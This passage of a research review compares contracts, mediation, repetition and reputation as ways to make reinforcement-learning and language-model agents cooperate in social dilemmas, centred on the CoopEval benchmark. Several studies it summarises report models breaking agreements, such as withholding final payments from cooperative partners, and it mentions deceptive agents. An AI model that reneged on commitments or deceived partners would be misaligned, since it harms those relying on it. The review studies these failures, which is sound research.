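Zhu, Subramanian and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment*, ran MOCA as a baseline on the running game, and the agents ended up in mutual defection after only a few iterations. They explain that without a specific contract space and hand-made rules, the agents found no contract they would all accept. Contracts had raised welfare in Christoffersen's prisoner's dilemma, so that success seems to have depended on the researchers' choice of contract.

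Zhu and colleagues also object that changing agents' rewards may not be feasible. In their alternative, each agent proposes an action for itself, sees what the others have proposed, and decides whether to commit. The environment carries out the proposed actions if all agents commit; otherwise, each agent chooses its action freely.

In the running game, agents defect if they have not committed, and each gets −2. An agent should therefore commit when both have proposed cooperation, because it then gets −1, and decline when it alone has proposed cooperation, because committing would give it −3. The option to decline makes it safe to propose cooperation. Mutual defection is still an equilibrium because an agent gains nothing by proposing cooperation to a partner that never proposes it. Zhu and colleagues therefore added a term to the training objective to discourage joint proposals that would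 leave any agent worse off than acting freely.

The agents reached mutual cooperation, with a total reward of −2. In a public goods game with a multiplier of 1.5, groups of up to ten agents agreed on more than 99 per cent of joint proposals when training included the extra term. These agents are not independent learners, because each works out how its proposals will affect the others' decisions to commit, using either the others' actual policies or its own estimates of them. The estimates were good enough in the running example, although learning was less steady at first.

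Some bargains are also harder to reach without payments. In another of their games, one agent can give up 1 so that the other gains 2, and both get 0 otherwise. No plan for a single round benefits both agents, so Zhu and colleagues had to let agents commit to several rounds at once. The agents then learned to take turns, which gives each an average of 0.5 per round. With a contract, the agent that gains 2 could pay the other 1.5, and each would gain 0.5 in a single round.

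### Imperfect observation and enforcement

The environment enforces Haupt and colleagues' contracts automatically by adding and subtracting the payments. If it collected the contract's fine of 1.5 in the running game only some of the time, the expected fine would shrink in proportion. Cooperation would stay dominant only if the fine were collected in more than two thirds of cases.

Mistakes about who did what have a similar effect. Suppose an observer misreads each agent's move with probability ε. A cooperator then pays the fine f with probability ε and a defector pays it with probability 1 − ε, so cooperation is the better choice if

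f(1 − 2ε) > 1

A fine of 1.5 tolerates errors in up to one case in six. A larger fine tolerates more, but it can make agents unwilling to sign. If the fine were 20 and the observer misread agent 2's cooperation one time in ten but made no other errors, agent 2 would expect −1 − 2 = −3 under the contract, so it would do better to refuse and get −2.

*Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Global Climate Policy Cooperation* (Moll-Elsborg, Lassen and Pereira, 2026) uses agreements that agents can break. Four identical countries, each an independent policy-gradient learner, set climate policy for 70 simulated years. Every year they exchange offers in pairs, each promising a level of effort to cut methane and requesting a level in return. They accept or refuse the offers and then choose what to do. A country that does less than it agreed incurs a fixed penalty, which nobody receives.

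A country can gain slightly by free-riding. If all four countries make the same effort, each gets −21.78. If one does less, it gets −21.69 and each of the others gets −21.87. The table gives the range over three runs at each penalty level. The group's reward excludes the penalties and would be −87.12 if all four made the same effort.

| Penalty | Group's reward | Peak warming (°C) | Highest average commitment |
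|---|---|---|---|
| None | −89.50 to −88.15 | 1.54–1.56 | not reported |
| Low | −85.86 to −85.10 | 1.47–1.48 | 0.68 |
| Medium | −85.57 to −85.25 | 1.47 | 0.83 |
| High | −88.53 to −85.71 | 1.47–1.48 | 0.32 |

Without a penalty, agreements were cheap talk and did little to stop free-riding. Countries broke between 5 and 15 of 69 commitments under the low penalty and none under the medium or high penalty, but under the high penalty they avoided ambitious commitments. Learners that are still exploring sometimes accidentally do less than they agreed to, and a heavy penalty for such accidents may teach them not to agree to much.

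Moll-Elsborg and colleagues present this as a trade-off between enforcement and participation, but the evidence for how it works is thin. Commitments were much weaker under the high penalty than under the medium one, yet warming was equally low, so the commitments alone cannot explain the improvement. The number of proposals a country accepted also ranged from 3 to 138 under the medium penalty.

Contracts in ordinary language must be interpreted as well as enforced. Yocum applied formal contracts to language-model agents in a 2024 thesis, and Wyse and colleagues compare contracts that a program executes with contracts that a judge model reads and applies. Without enforcement, language models often break their agreements. In *Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language* (Sajja, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2026), models negotiated and carried out a catering contract, and they defected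 on cooperative partners in 16 to 90 per cent of episodes. Direct instructions or institutional incentives in the prompt reduced this to between 2.8 and 13.1 per cent, but the models also earned significantly less.

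## Four mechanisms compared on language-model agents

The experiments in earlier sections used different agents, games and payoffs, so they cannot show whether contracts work better than repetition, for example. Researchers usually have to rebuild a learner before it can use another mechanism, but a language model can read the rules of any of them. Tewolde and colleagues took advantage of this in CoopEval, a benchmark they presented at the International Conference on Machine Learning in 2026. They kept the games and models fixed and changed only the mechanism:

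- **Repetition:** agents play the same partners again and see what everyone did in recent rounds.
- **Reputation:** agents meet new partners every round and see a record of those partners' recent games.
- **Mediation:** agents may delegate their move to a mediator, a third party with a published plan.
- **Contracts:** agents may agree on payments that depend on what each of them does.

They left out cheap talk because defection stays dominant whatever the agents say to each other.

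### The games and the models

Two of the four games appeared in the first section: the running prisoner's dilemma with 3 added to every reward, and the three-player public goods game with a multiplier of 1.5.

In the traveller's dilemma, two sellers each name a price from 2 to 5. If the prices are equal, each seller earns that price. Otherwise the seller with the lower price earns that price plus 2, and the other earns the lower price minus 2. Two sellers at 5 earn 5 each, but either could earn 6 by dropping to 4. Undercutting also pays at 4 and at 3, so both end up at 2 and earn 2 each.

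In the trust game, an investor decides whether to entrust 4 units to a business owner who already holds 1 of the investor's units. The business quadruples whatever it holds, and the owner decides at the same time as the investor whether to share the result equally. If the investor invests, each gets 10 when the owner shares, but the owner gets 20 and the investor nothing when the owner keeps everything. Keeping everything is the owner's dominant action, so a rational investor keeps the 4 units, and each player ends up with 4.

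The six agents were GPT-4o, from 2024, and five from 2025: Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, Qwen3-30B, and Gemini 3 Flash with and without reasoning. Newer models have since replaced them. Each agent was prompted to maximise its own total points, with neutral labels for the actions instead of words like "defect". Agents stated a probability for each action, and a program used those probabilities to pick one at random, because language models are poor at acting randomly.

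Every combination of models played three times, producing more than 50,000 decisions. In the repetition and reputation conditions, the prompt gave an 80 per cent chance of another round and showed the last three rounds. In the running game, a trigger strategy needs only a 50 per cent chance of another round to sustain cooperation.

### Defection without a mechanism

Without a mechanism, the five newer agents defected in all four games, usually 100 per cent of the time. GPT-4o cooperated about half the time, except in the public goods game, where it kept its unit about 80 per cent of the time. In its explanations, it sometimes identified the dominant action correctly and then recommended a random choice to "stay unpredictable".

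Earlier studies had found that models trained to reason cooperate less than other models. Tewolde and colleagues found that Qwen and the version of Gemini without reasoning defected too. They speculate that this is because developers now train all their models on text written by reasoning models. The instruction to maximise points also matters because it rules out caring about the other player. The results therefore show how the models pursue a selfish goal, not how they would behave if they chose their own.

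### A mediator in the running game

Suppose a mediator cooperates on behalf of both agents if both delegate, and defects on behalf of an agent that delegates alone. The table gives agent 1's reward in the running game.

| | Agent 2 delegates | Agent 2 cooperates | Agent 2 defects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 delegates | −1 | 0 | −2 |
| Agent 1 cooperates | −3 | −1 | −3 |
| Agent 1 defects | −2 | 0 | −2 |

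Delegating is never worse than defecting, and it is better by 1 if agent 2 also delegates. If agent 2 delegates with probability d, agent 1 earns d more on average by delegating than by defecting. A learner that follows its own reward would learn to delegate as long as its partner sometimes did, but it would learn slowly while d was small. The mechanism requires no payments between agents.

If the mediator also cooperated when only one player delegated, delegating would be the same as cooperating, and defection would be dominant again.

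In the traveller's dilemma, a mediator cannot make delegating the best reply to every partner, because it has to name one fixed price for a lone delegator and the best price depends on the partner's. A price of 4 is the best reply to a seller at 5 and earns 6, but it earns only 1 against a seller at 3, where the best reply is 2. An agent that expects its partner not to delegate may therefore do better by choosing its own price. Delegating is still the best reply to a partner that delegates, provided the mediator names 5 for two delegators and a low price for one.

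### How the agents chose mediators and contracts

Each agent proposed a design for the mediator, stating which action the mediator would take for each possible number of delegators. All the agents then saw the proposals and approved as many as they liked. The proposal with the most approvals won, and the program broke ties at random.

Contracts went through the same steps. Each proposal set one payment per action, which applied to every player that took that action. For example, a contract for the running game might let each cooperator collect 2 from its partner, which makes cooperation dominant, as the fine of 1.5 did in the previous section. The contract that won the vote took effect only after every agent signed it.

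The same payments applied to everyone, so a proposer in a symmetric game could not add a fee for itself, as the proposer in the previous section could. The language-model agents also wrote the whole contract, while the reinforcement learners in that section chose only the size of a payment in a contract that researchers had designed.

### What theory promises

Tewolde and colleagues prove that every mechanism except the simpler form of reputation can support, in a subgame-perfect equilibrium, any outcome that is better for every player than some Nash equilibrium of the single-shot game. For repetition and reputation, the theorem also assumes that another round is likely enough. The proofs all use a version of the trigger strategy, in which agents follow a plan that leads to the better outcome and return to the original equilibrium if anyone departs from the plan.

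Reputation comes in two forms because a defection can be a punishment. Suppose agent B defected on agent A in its last game. If A had been exploiting others, B was punishing A and deserves cooperation from its next partner. If A had a clean record, B was exploiting A. An agent that sees only B's record cannot tell which happened. We'll call it extended reputation when agents also see the records of B's earlier partners, of those partners' partners, and so on, and simple reputation when they don't. The theorem covers only extended reputation. For simple reputation, the proven guarantee is weaker. Cooperation can be a Nash equilibrium, but that equilibrium may rest on threats that agents would not want to carry out. The same weaker guarantee applies to repetition and both forms of reputation when agents see only a few past rounds, as they did in the experiments.

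The theorem does not rule out bad equilibria. Universal defection, with every contract refused, is still a subgame-perfect equilibrium. Haupt and colleagues prove that every equilibrium with contracts is efficient, but their game has different rules. In its two-agent version, one agent proposes a contract and the other alone decides whether it takes effect, so the other accepts any contract that leaves it better off. In CoopEval, both agents must sign, and neither sees the other's decision first. Both may therefore refuse a good contract because neither can bring it into effect alone, as with the simultaneous votes in the previous section. The bad equilibrium is fragile, however, since signing a good contract is never worse than refusing it.

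### Results

The table puts all the games on one scale, where 0 is the payoff if everyone defects and 1 is the payoff if everyone cooperates. The averages give every model equal weight. The last column shows the average after simulated selection among the models.

| Mechanism | Prisoner's dilemma | Public goods | Traveller's dilemma | Trust | Average | After selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
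| None | 0.10 | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| Repetition | 0.77 | 0.33 | 0.36 | 0.89 | 0.59 | 0.99 |
| Simple reputation | 0.41 | 0.17 | 0.04 | 0.67 | 0.32 | not calculated |
| Extended reputation | 0.36 | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.43 | 0.23 | not calculated |
| Mediation | 0.83 | 0.47 | 0.67 | 0.81 | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| Contracts | 0.84 | 0.88 | 0.71 | 0.78 | 0.80 | 1.00 |

Contracts did best on average, but nearly all of their lead over mediation comes from the public goods game. The two were almost level in the prisoner's dilemma, and repetition beat both in the trust game. Tewolde and colleagues attribute mediation's lower average to GPT-4o and Qwen, which did not delegate consistently. Inconsistent delegation does more harm in a group of three, where one agent's refusal to delegate is enough to stop a mediator that waits for everyone.

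The mechanisms ranked in almost the reverse order in a stag hunt, which the researchers added as a check. Agents averaged 3.7 points without a mechanism, 4.3 with contracts, 4.7 with mediation, 4.8 with repetition and 4.9 to 5.0 with reputation. In a stag hunt, an agent needs only some reason to expect cooperation, and a partner's record can provide one. Contracts seemed to confuse GPT-4o and Qwen, which averaged only 3.5 points each with them.

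The agents mostly gave selfish reasons for cooperating. GPT-5.2, itself one of the six agents, sorted the explanations into 15 categories, and maximising one's own payoff was among the most common under every mechanism. The mechanisms are meant to give agents selfish reasons to cooperate, so that cooperation does not depend on goodwill.

### Selection among models

The main results weight all six models equally, as if they were equally common. In practice, users might switch to whichever model earns them most. To simulate this, the researchers used replicator dynamics, a method from evolutionary biology in which types that do better than average become more common.

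Each model starts with a sixth of the population. At each of 1,000 steps, the program multiplies a model's share by e^(0.1f), where f is the model's average payoff against the current population, then rescales the shares to add up to 1. A model that earns 1 point more than another doubles its share relative to the other in about seven steps. Payoffs change because a model that profits from exploiting others earns less as exploitable partners disappear. In one example from the public goods game with contracts, Qwen began with the second-highest payoff of the six and finished with the second-lowest.

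The running game shows why a mechanism can reverse the direction of selection. If half the population always cooperates and half always defects, cooperators average −2 and defectors −1, so defectors take over. GPT-4o declined in this way without a mechanism. Once it had almost vanished, the other models had nobody to exploit, and the average fell from 0.07 to 0.02. With the mediator described above, if half the population always delegates and half always defects, delegators average −1.5 and defectors −2, so delegators take over.

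When the game is repeated, the result depends on each strategy's starting share of the population. If the chance of another round is 80 per cent, a trigger player gets a weighted average of −1 per round against another trigger player and −2.2 against a constant defector. The defector gets −1.6 against a trigger player and −2 against another defector. Trigger players therefore spread only if they make up more than a quarter of the population. A score of 0.99 after selection from six equally common models might not hold in a population that starts with few reciprocators.

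The simulation also only reweights six fixed models, so no model learns and no new type can appear that exploits the survivors. *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (2026) describes an experiment by Vallinder and Hughes that did allow new strategies. For ten generations, agents played a game in which giving to others left the giver with less. The better-performing half of each generation survived, and new agents wrote their strategies after getting advice from the survivors. Cooperation rose among copies of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, did not reliably rise among copies of Gemini 1.5 and fell among copies of GPT-4o. Selection may not fully explain these results, because the models may have tended to drift in one direction whenever they wrote a new strategy.

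Tirapongprasert and colleagues applied replicator dynamics to the neutral, benevolent and deceptive agents from their repeated prisoner's dilemma. Without messages, a population of neutral agents was a stable end point in 86 per cent of draws and a population of deceptive agents in 26 per cent. With cheap-talk messages, selection eliminated deceptive agents, and a population of benevolent agents was the stable end point in 70 per cent of draws.

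### Why did more information not help?

Extended reputation has the stronger theoretical guarantee but the lower score. The models do not seem to have used the extra records as the theory requires. When a partner had defected in the previous round, the models defected against it 80 to 100 per cent of the time. They also cooperated less with partners that had just cooperated than with partners that had no record yet, so a good record did little to help an agent. In the first round of the public goods game and the traveller's dilemma, all but the Gemini agents already free-rode or undercut 50 to 100 per cent of the time.

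Tewolde, in *A Science of Cooperation Infrastructure*, suggests that mediation and contracts are easier for agents to read than a history. A contract states the new payoffs, and a mediator reduces the problem to whether to delegate. An agent has to interpret a history before acting on it, so more history may just add clutter. The agents also had no way to agree on what counts as a good record. Under reputation, they mentioned uncertainty about the other players in 58 per cent of their explanations, far more than under the other mechanisms.

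The gap in average score between the two forms of reputation is less reliable than it looks. Most of it comes from the trust game, and in the prisoner's dilemma, which form did better depended on how many rounds the agents could see. Extended reputation scored 0.54 with two rounds, 0.36 with three and 0.41 with four, compared with 0.49, 0.41 and 0.42 for simple reputation. Extended reputation was also ahead when the chance of another round was 90 per cent. But both forms scored higher with two rounds than with three or four, so a longer history still does not seem to have helped.

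*The Memory Curse* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) found a similar effect in a larger experiment on repeated games. Seven openly available models played four social dilemmas with the same partners for up to 500 rounds. The experiment varied how many past rounds the models could see, from none to 80. Longer histories reduced cooperation in 18 of the 28 combinations of model and game. In the other ten, cooperation stayed at 95 per cent or more throughout. In the prisoner's dilemma, for example, GPT-OSS-20B cooperated 92 per cent of the time when it saw two past rounds and 21 per cent when it saw 80.

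Liu and colleagues think that an occasional defection provokes retaliation, and that the record of both stays in the prompt and makes further defection more likely. When they replaced this record with an equally long record of cooperation, the agents cooperated much more, so length alone did not explain the defection. In CoopEval, repetition worked about equally well whether agents saw two, three or four rounds. The effect may appear only with longer histories or with the more complicated records that reputation involves.

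Reputation can also work better in other forms. *The Reciprocity Gradient* (2026) describes an experiment in which self-interested language-model agents sustained cooperation through gossip. Before acting, each agent read what others had written. Agents that gossip share their judgements of others' conduct, whereas the agents in CoopEval had to form their own from a list of moves.

### The quality of the proposals

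Most agents could design a useful mechanism. In the prisoner's dilemma and the trust game, 80 to 89 per cent of the proposed mediators made it an equilibrium for everyone to delegate and cooperate. The share was about 22 percentage points lower in the other two games, mainly because of weak proposals from GPT-4o, Qwen and GPT-5.2. Of the proposed contracts, 94 per cent in the public goods game and 81 per cent in the prisoner's dilemma ensured that cooperating was never worse than defecting.

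Contracts for the trust game were harder to write. For most models, only 50 to 67 per cent of proposals made cooperation stable, although the figure for Claude was 83 per cent. One reason may be the size of the payments. An owner gains 10 by keeping everything, so a contract has to shift the owner's payoffs by at least 10, compared with 1 in the prisoner's dilemma. The trust game is also the only one of the four games in which the players have different roles. Wyse and colleagues likewise found that language-model agents did poorly in a bargaining task when the two sides were in unequal positions.

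Voting made up for many bad proposals, because a group needs only one good design. In most settings, at least one proposal won unanimous approval 70 to 90 per cent of the time, and the agents signed the winning contracts at an even higher rate.

Contracts nevertheless produced large differences between models. On the common scale, Claude averaged 0.56, while Gemini without reasoning averaged 1.14. Scores above 1 are possible because an agent can collect payments on top of what it earns in the game. In the public goods game, Claude averaged 0.85 points, less than the 1 point it would get if nobody contributed. Qwen averaged 1.78, more than the 1.5 that full cooperation gives. The average for all models was 1.44 and hardly varied between repetitions, so Claude's losses must have gone to other agents.

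Tewolde and colleagues call Claude "overly nice" under contracts. A contract that favours contributing never takes money, on balance, from an agent that contributes, so the most likely explanation for Claude's loss is that it sometimes contributed under a badly designed contract that charged it for contributing. Claude's average has a standard error of 0.62, so a few contracts with very large payments could account for the whole loss. The problem usually disappeared after selection, once GPT-4o and Qwen had become less common.

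### How far the ranking can be trusted

Three repetitions are too few to compare particular pairs of models, so the researchers rely on averages over many combinations. Those averages cover only four small games. They also compare particular designs, as Tewolde stresses, and a reputation system with an agreed norm or a contract without a vote might rank differently. The program carried out every mediator's plan and collected every payment at no cost to the agents. This free enforcement favours mediation and contracts in the comparison, because repetition and reputation don't need it.

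Newer models still defect without a mechanism. In *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026) gave the single-shot prisoner's dilemma to nine models, including GPT-5.4 mini, Grok 4.20, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Kimi K2.6. All defected essentially every time except GPT-4o, which again chose roughly at random.

They then tested telling the agents how similar they are to each other. Suppose agent 1 believes that if it switches from defection to cooperation, agent 2 will also switch with probability b and otherwise keep defecting. Agent 1 then expects −b − 3(1 − b) = −3 + 2b from cooperating, which is more than the −2 from mutual defection if b is above 1/2. Philosophers disagree about this reasoning because agent 1's choice does not cause agent 2's. Even so, six of the nine models always defected at a similarity score of 0 per cent and always cooperated once the score reached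 somewhere between 60 and 80 per cent. GPT-5.4 mini defected at every score.

Of the models, only DeepSeek and Gemma recognised that a score based on coin tosses was meaningless. With scores calculated from the models' real answers to questions about morality or personality, the agents reached about 0.72 on CoopEval's scale. Kundu and colleagues rank this result second, just above mediation, but they compare a result from the prisoner's dilemma with averages over four games. In the prisoner's dilemma alone, repetition, mediation and contracts all scored higher, though those tests used somewhat older models.

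Contracts no longer did best in a more complex environment. Ng and Shen (2026), in *Formal Mechanisms for Market Stability in Self-Interested Agent Societies*, simulated a market in which 18 copies of DeepSeek-V3 each produced one of three goods and needed the other two. An agent could cheat by accepting a trade and then keeping both sides' goods. Over 200 rounds, the researchers added up to 16 saboteurs that always cheated. Honest agents earned an average of 1,556 with mediation, 1,209 with communication alone, 1,130 with contracts and 1,105 with a public reputation score.

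Contracts in this market required several steps for each trade, and agents could break them by paying a fixed penalty of 6. They broke 21 per cent of the contracts that came due, and trade volume was less than a quarter of what it was without contracts. Mediation took a single step, and neither side could cheat once both had delegated. However, Ng and Shen ran each condition only once. In a later run with mediation, a different set of saboteurs accidentally raised honest agents' earnings by 14 per cent, which is more than the difference between contracts and communication alone. Mediation's lead of 29 per cent is therefore more convincing than the ranking of the other mechanisms.

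The catering contracts from the previous section had no enforcement and were tested on newer models (Claude Opus 5, Gemini 3.6 Flash and GPT-5.6 Sol). As a customer, GPT-5.6 Sol broke its contract with a cooperative supplier in 90 per cent of games, typically by withholding the last payment after all the goods had arrived. Sajja and colleagues also made the terms easier, to check whether the models broke contracts because the terms were too hard to meet, but breaches remained about as common.
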